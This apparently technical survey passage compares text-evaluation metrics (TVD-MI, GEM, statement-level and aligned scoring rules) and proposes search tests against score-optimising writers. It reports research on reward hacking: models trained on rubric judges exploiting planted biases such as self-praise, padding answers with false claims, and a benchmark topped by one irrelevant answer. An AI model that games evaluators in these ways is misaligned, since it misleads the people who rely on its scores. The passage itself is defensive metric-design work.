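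These intervals rule out a rise of 0.10 or more on any of the five datasets. Part of the steadiness comes from asking the model more questions. If each reference has ten statements, the model answers 50 questions about each candidate, compared with five for TVD-MI. A fairer comparison would give TVD-MI the same number of answers.

All three of the statement-level metric's failures involved surface reports, on news summaries and the two question-answering datasets, where that test may be unfair.

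All seven of GEM's failures came from peer reviews, five of them from the ICLR 2026 conference, where every manipulation except filler raised the GEM score. A more positive tone raised it by 0.13 standard deviations and rephrasing by 0.07. On ICLR 2023 reviews, rephrasing lowered the score by 0.06 when GPT-4o did it and by 0.11 when Llama 3.1 did.

The looser rewriting prompt of 2026 may explain the change, but the papers were also different, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had replaced GPT-4o in the step that standardises style. Applying both prompts to the same reviews could test this explanation.

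### Robertson and Koyejo's ten domains

Robertson and Koyejo used their ten tasks (two in translation, seven in summarisation and one in peer review) to test whether TVD-MI gives higher scores to texts that preserve information than to texts that degrade it.

TVD-MI scored the informative group higher in all ten domains, by between 1.8 standard deviations (peer reviews) and 7.2 (summaries of Reddit posts). GPT-4o mini, judging without the source text, favored the informative group by more than 0.5 standard deviations in only four domains and preferred the less informative group in three. With the source text, it exceeded 0.5 in nine.

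Telling individual texts apart is much harder than these large differences suggest. In a second test, Robertson and Koyejo calculated how often a pair of faithful texts scored higher on TVD-MI than a faithful text paired with a bad one. Chance would give 50 per cent. The rate was 70 to 77 per cent in translation and summarisation but only 54 per cent in peer review. If scores were normally distributed, a rate of 73 per cent would mean a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The much larger differences above probably come from averaging over many texts and comparisons.

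Some individual results show what the metric misses:

| Text | TVD-MI | Judge without the source |
|---|---|---|
| News: human summary | 0.636 | 0.117 |
| News: faithful model summary | 0.702 | 0.832 |
| News: summary with an invented conspiracy | 0.623 | 0.777 |
| Peer review: human review | 0.818 | 0.383 |
| Peer review: faithful model review | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| Peer review: low-effort model review | 0.894 | 0.777 |

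The judge's preference for the conspiracy over the human summary is alarming, but TVD-MI hardly distinguishes the two, presumably because a fabricated story about an event still shares many details with other accounts of it. TVD-MI also scores low-effort model reviews above human ones. Nearly all the comparison texts came from GPT-4o mini, which may have given that model's reviews an advantage.

Robertson and Koyejo also made four surface changes to the Reddit summaries. Adding a fixed string of X's raised TVD-MI by 0.029 points, which is within the largest margin of error they report for these changes, 0.05. Inserting markers derived from the context raised it by 0.113, though such markers can carry information about the source. After the changes, TVD-MI ranked pairs correctly 71 to 76 per cent of the time, down from 77 per cent. The judge given the source text was correct 54 to 67 per cent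 of the time.

### Scoring against a trusted answer

A course instructor often reviews some homework submissions herself, and her reviews can serve as trusted answers for scoring the students' reviews. For such cases, Wu and Hartline (2024), in *ElicitationGPT*, adapted the proper scoring rules used for forecasts:

1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of many submissions to one assignment and lists the points they make, such as "the base case is wrong".
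2. For each submission and point, the model records whether the instructor's review agrees, disagrees or does not address the point.
3. The share of submissions for which the instructor agrees gives each point's prior probability.
4. The model reads the student's review in the same way.
5. A proper scoring rule compares the student's answers with the instructor's.

One rule they use is called V-shaped. Suppose the base case is wrong in 20 per cent of submissions. The scores for that point are then:

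| The student's review | Base case is wrong | Base case is fine |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is wrong | 1 | 0.375 |
| Does not mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Says it is fine | 0 | 0.625 |

A student who has not read the proof gains nothing by guessing. If she claims an error, her expected score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, the same as for saying nothing. Finding a rare error raises the score much more than confirming that a usually correct step is correct. Unlike in the statement-level metric, falsely claiming an error lowers the score by 0.125, as long as the claim concerns a point on the list.

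The developer can average the scores for all the points, or score only the point on which the student's report departs most from the prior. Scoring only that point motivates effort better but is noisier.

Wu and Hartline found that these scores agreed closely with the instructor's scores for the students' reviews, and more closely than scores from older rules applied to the students' numerical grades. The text scores were also better aligned with students' overall course grades than the instructor's review scores were, even though peer reviewing counts towards the overall grade, which should favour the instructor's scores.

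A proper rule can still weight points differently from the way a teacher would. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore choose the rule that best matches a set of target scores, which can come from an instructor or an AI judge. They minimise the average squared difference from the targets while requiring that a student who knows the truth does best by reporting it and one who knows only the prior does best by saying nothing. With a judge as the target, the method keeps some of the judge's preferences without rewarding students for made-up comments. Lu and colleagues report a smaller error and a higher correlation with the target scores than ElicitationGPT.

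Both methods need many submissions to the same assignment to calculate the priors. A poor list of points makes the scores less useful but does not reward lying. Misreading a review is more serious, because the guarantee of properness weakens as the model makes more mistakes. Xu and colleagues (2026) tested neither method, so it remains unclear how well the methods withstand hedging and rephrasing.

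### What the metrics cost

Suppose a developer tests 200 texts in their original form and after each of 12 alterations, which makes 2,600 versions. TVD-MI with one matched and four negative references needs 13,000 yes-or-no questions. The statement-level metric needs about 130,000 if each reference has ten statements and each prompt contains one statement. Putting all the statements from a reference into one prompt would reduce this to 13,000 prompts, but the answers might influence one another. The developer has to split each reference into statements only once.

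GEM needs one model to standardise each text and another to compute the probabilities. Each probability calculation took Xu and colleagues (2024) about half a second on a single powerful graphics card, so the calculations for 2,600 versions and 200 references would take less than half an hour. A small model seems to be enough. When they ranked language models by the quality of their reviews, using GEM scores from the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the two rankings correlated at 0.93.

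### Choosing a metric

When trusted answers exist for many versions of the same task, such as a marked homework assignment, an aligned scoring rule is the natural choice. It is the only option here that both penalises some false claims and adjusts to the teacher's priorities.

If the only references are other people's attempts and the scores will reward or train writers, the statement-level metric has the best evidence so far. It needs a separate check for false claims, and it is likely to agree only weakly with human ratings of summaries or medical answers.

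GEM is cheaper for peer review if the developer can run an open model. GEM-S is preferable when readers already have the abstract, but Xu and colleagues (2026) did not run their harder tests on it, so the developer should run those herself. TVD-MI is best kept for detecting texts on the wrong topic or comparing systems by their average scores over many texts.

An AI judge still ranks texts better than the statement-level metric does when the writers are not trying to raise their scores. A developer who relies on a judge can run the metric alongside it. If the judge's average score rises from month to month while the metric's score stays flat, the writers have probably learned to polish their texts without adding information.

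## Testing against a writer that optimises the score

The twelve alterations show only how a metric responds to twelve known changes. A writer who keeps the highest-scoring of many drafts, or a system trained on the score, will find other changes that raise it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own tests and call for future tests to include an adversary that searches for ways to raise the score without adding task-relevant information.

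Searching is also a stricter test of a metric because the writer keeps the best result, while a fixed test measures the average. Suppose rephrasing changes a review's score at random, with an average change of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The metric passes the rephrasing test because the average change is 0, but a writer who generates 16 independent rephrasings and submits the highest-scoring one gains about 0.88 on average.

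In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues topped automatic leaderboards by giving the same irrelevant answer to every question.

### The search test

1. Before seeing any scores, the developer fixes the search budget, which is the largest number of rewrites per text.
2. She gives a language model each candidate and asks for rewrites that might score higher without making new claims. The model does not get the source document or the references.
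3. She scores the rewrites and keeps the highest-scoring of n, for n = 1, 4, 16 and so on up to the budget.
4. People, or an independent check, count the correct, task-relevant statements in each original and each winner.
5. She plots the average score and the average count against n.

Some of the rise in score will be luck. If a metric's random error has a standard deviation of 0.3, the best of 16 equally good rewrites will score about 0.53 above their average. The developer should therefore score each winner again with fresh model calls, or with a different reference if the metric always gives the same answer. She should keep the first score too, because writers who can run the exact metric before they submit will benefit from its chance errors as well as from the features it consistently rewards.

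Keeping the highest-scoring rewrite also leaks information from the reference. The rewriting model is never given the reference, but the score depends on it, so if some rewrites contain guesses, the highest-scoring one will tend to contain correct guesses. Choosing one of n texts can add at most log₂ n bits of information about the reference, or 4 bits when n is 16. The data-processing inequality does not rule out a rise in score from this selection.

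Searching over instructions instead of texts avoids the leak. The model proposes n general rewriting instructions, and the developer picks the one that raises the average score most on half of the tasks. She then applies it once to each text from the other half. The rewriter uses only the candidate at this stage (unless it memorised the references in training), so any rise in score beyond noise is an error in the metric. This version is also closer to training, since a trained model applies learned habits to new tasks.

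### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer runs the test on 100 reviews, once against an AI judge and once against a metric based on mutual information. Each result is the average change in score from the first scoring to the second, in standard deviations.

| Rewrites per review (n) | Judge: score | Judge: statements | Metric: score | Metric: statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
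| 1 | +0.10 | 6.0 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| 4 | +0.35 | 6.0 | −0.03 | 5.9 |
| 16 | +0.60 | 5.9 | −0.02 | 6.0 |
| 64 | +0.80 | 5.9 | 0.00 | 5.9 |
| 256 | +0.95 | 5.8 | −0.01 | 5.9 |

Suppose that deleting one statement lowers the judge's score by 0.2. The rise of 0.95 would then correspond to nearly five extra statements. The winning rewrites contain slightly fewer statements than the originals, so the judge fails the test.

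To pass, a metric's score must stay below the developer's preset margin at every n up to the budget. If the margin is 0.10 and the confidence intervals extend 0.09 to either side, the second metric passes.

If the score and the count rise together, the rewrites may deserve their higher scores. The developer then has to find out where the new information came from, because the rewriter was not supposed to have any.

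A flat curve may only mean that the rewriter was poor at finding changes that raise the score. As a control, the developer can run the same search against GPT-4o mini as a judge, which failed most of the fixed manipulation tests. If the search cannot raise even that judge's scores, it is too weak to show that another metric resists manipulation.

### How much searching is enough

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of this question. A reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human ratings were too expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a writer against a smaller model's score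 and tracked how the large model, which they called the gold standard, scored the results.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best of n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the writer's output has moved from where it started. For the best of n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

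With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score changes like this:

| n | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A developer who stopped at 16 would see only improvement.

Random error alone cannot explain the fall. If a score is quality plus independent, normally distributed error, selecting for the score also selects for quality, but less efficiently. For the earlier invented metric, whose error had twice the standard deviation of quality, a fifth of any rise in score would be a rise in quality. As Gao and colleagues point out, a fall in the gold score needs another explanation, such as a feature that the smaller model wrongly rewards.

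Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) suggests that more data brings slowly diminishing returns. The peak gain rose roughly linearly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of training comparisons, which ranged from 600 to 300,000. By that formula, doubling the data beyond 300,000 would add about a tenth as much as the whole 500-fold increase did.

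*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not fix overoptimization in these methods and may have made it worse. The study used GPT-4's comparisons as a proxy for quality so, like the original experiment, it does not directly show when people would have stopped seeing an improvement.

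The budget should match how the score will be used. A student with a chatbot may try ten versions of her review, so a budget of 64 rewrites would leave ample room. For a metric that will train a model, even 60,000 rewrites may be too few, because d grows very slowly with n, so the developer should also do a short training run with a small model. Gao and colleagues found that selecting rewrites and training a model looked much more alike at equal scores from the smaller reward model than at equal d. The developer can therefore compare the two methods by plotting the number of statements against the score.

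It is hard to say in advance how long that run should be. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in an AI judge and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its scores. The judge gave a bonus of 0.5 for a feature such as self-praise, and the researchers tracked the score with and without the bonus. The model began to exploit the bias in six of eight settings and never did in the other two. The exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478 of training, so a run stopped at step 100 would have caught only two of the six cases.

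The model tended to find a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already accompanied good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that training then reinforces the two together. A short training run may therefore reveal biases toward features that often accompany good answers but miss other biases.

### Who may see the metric

Keeping the metric secret makes it harder to game, but every published score reveals something about it. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar problem in *Strategic Evaluation: Incentivizing AI Capability Coverage with Private Benchmarks*. An evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter, and a developer trains a model to do well on her test. If she publishes a fixed set of tasks, he has no reason to work on anything else, but if she draws tasks at random and keeps them private until the test, he does better by preparing for everything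 she might plausibly ask.

Repeated testing reduces this advantage. In one version of their model, the upper bound on the evaluator's loss is proportional to m/(m + F), where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and F is the total number of tasks. With 1,000 tasks and ten revealed in each round, the bound reaches 9 per cent of its maximum after ten rounds and 50 per cent after 100. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows this growth but makes each score noisier.

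These results are about benchmark tasks, but they suggest a sensible policy for text metrics. The developer can assume that writers know how the metric works, as the builders of BABEL largely knew how e-rater worked, and describe the metric to the rewriting model in the search test. She can keep private what is easy to replace, such as the particular references and negative references.

Another option is to vary the criteria during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge scores each training step on a random subset of the criteria, so the model has no fixed target to optimise. This should make any single criterion harder to exploit, but it cannot add criteria missing from the full list.

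### Training on rubric scores

Recent experiments show how far a score can diverge from quality when a model is trained on it. In these experiments, each question has a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, such as that a medical answer should mention a certain side effect. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. The training judge was GPT-4o mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but did not influence the training.

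With the weaker judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39 per cent of these at the start and 65 per cent by the end. In science, the rate rose from 63 to 75 per cent. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

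Results were similar on HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Its training score did not show this decline, because it kept rising until the end or very close to it.

The judges made ordinary mistakes. They accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred a claim the answer never made, or gave credit for being on roughly the right topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions.

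Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. The panel of three models compared medical answers from the model trained with the stronger judge against answers from the untrained model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86 per cent of questions. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78 per cent. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

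About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that the link is a correlation, and they ran each configuration only once. Their panel also consists of models, which agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but this does not validate the models' overall preferences.

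These results suggest a risk in training a model on the statement-level metric of Xu and colleagues. That metric also has no penalty for false claims, so the model could learn to make many specific guesses. None of the twelve fixed alterations tests for this.

### Protecting the independent check

The check in the search test must have different weaknesses from the metric. Another AI judge may not be different enough. *CARE* (2026) notes that reward models trained on the same data share errors on unfamiliar texts, and that averaging several models cannot remove these errors.

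In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training with the planted bonus for self-praise lowered a model's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 31.7 to 23.7, while training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, the model trained with the bonus scored 10.5, slightly above its 10.3 before training. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge happened to favour the habits the model had learned.

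*Rubric Dropout* checks for gaming by using a stronger judge from another model family and looking for a training score that rises while the stronger judge's score falls. This pattern is good evidence of gaming, because a constant bias in either judge only shifts a whole curve up or down and so cannot produce it. The absence of the pattern is much weaker evidence that there is no gaming, because if both judges score confident prose higher and the writer's prose becomes more confident with every step, both curves will rise.

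Counting statements is safer than asking for another rating, which padding could raise. The counters should see the originals and the winning rewrites in random order, without the scores, and count repeated points only once. They should record false statements separately. The developer can also mix in some rewrites in which she has added or removed a known fact. If the counters miss most of these changes, an unchanged count is little evidence that the winning rewrites added no information.

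Finally, she should use the check sparingly. Suppose she compares 20 versions of a model that are equally good, and each average count has a standard error of 0.1 statements. The version with the highest count will appear about 0.19 statements better than average by chance. If she uses the check to choose a version or decide when to stop training, she needs a fresh set of texts and counts for the final evaluation.

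### Training on peer-prediction scores

If mutual information is harder to game than a judge's rating, it might also make a better training reward. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proves that truthful answers maximise one such reward when the other models are truthful. Such a proof shows which behaviour earns the highest reward, but training may not produce that behaviour.

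Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, ran this test on an 8-billion-parameter model that had become less truthful after malicious fine-tuning. An answer scored well if it helped a separate language model predict other models' answers to the same question, much as in GEM. They trained the model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs.

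The model also recovered most of the accuracy it had lost on questions with known answers, which had played no part in the reward. It did so even when the predicting model had only 135 million parameters, and the method worked better than training on ratings from an AI judge with 7 billion. However, Qiu and colleagues collected the pairs before training began, so the model could not try new answers and see which ones raised the score. The experiment therefore tested whether training towards higher scores improves the model, which is a much easier test for the score to pass than continued optimisation.

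Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, use a similar score in an unusual way. Three small models answer a maths question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. An earlier answer's score, r, is the increase in the log probability of the reference once the model has its own answer to look at. Each model then trains on its own answer with weight

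1 / (1 + e^(r/3)).

An answer with r = 3 gets a weight of 0.27, and one with r = −3 gets 0.73. Higher-scoring answers therefore produce smaller updates, so the training does not push a model to raise its score.

Feng and colleagues describe the larger updates as corrections to answers that fit poorly with those of the group. But the printed formula makes the model more likely to repeat its own answer, and this effect is strongest when that answer predicts the reference badly. It is not obvious why this should help.

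Accuracy improved by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of maths problems. One Qwen model rose from 85.8 to 90.2 per cent on a set of arithmetic problems, but only to 86.9 when trained on the majority answer. Some gains were too small to distinguish from chance. For example, a Gemma model rose from 56.6 to 57.5 per cent on the same problems, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs. Improvement usually slowed over the five passes through the data.

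Checking answers against a correct number is a strict outside test, because better wording can't make a wrong number right. But the models had trained on the test questions, without the answers, and Feng and colleagues leave testing on unseen questions to future work. The experiment also provides little evidence about reviews or summaries, where a model has many more ways to raise a score without being right.
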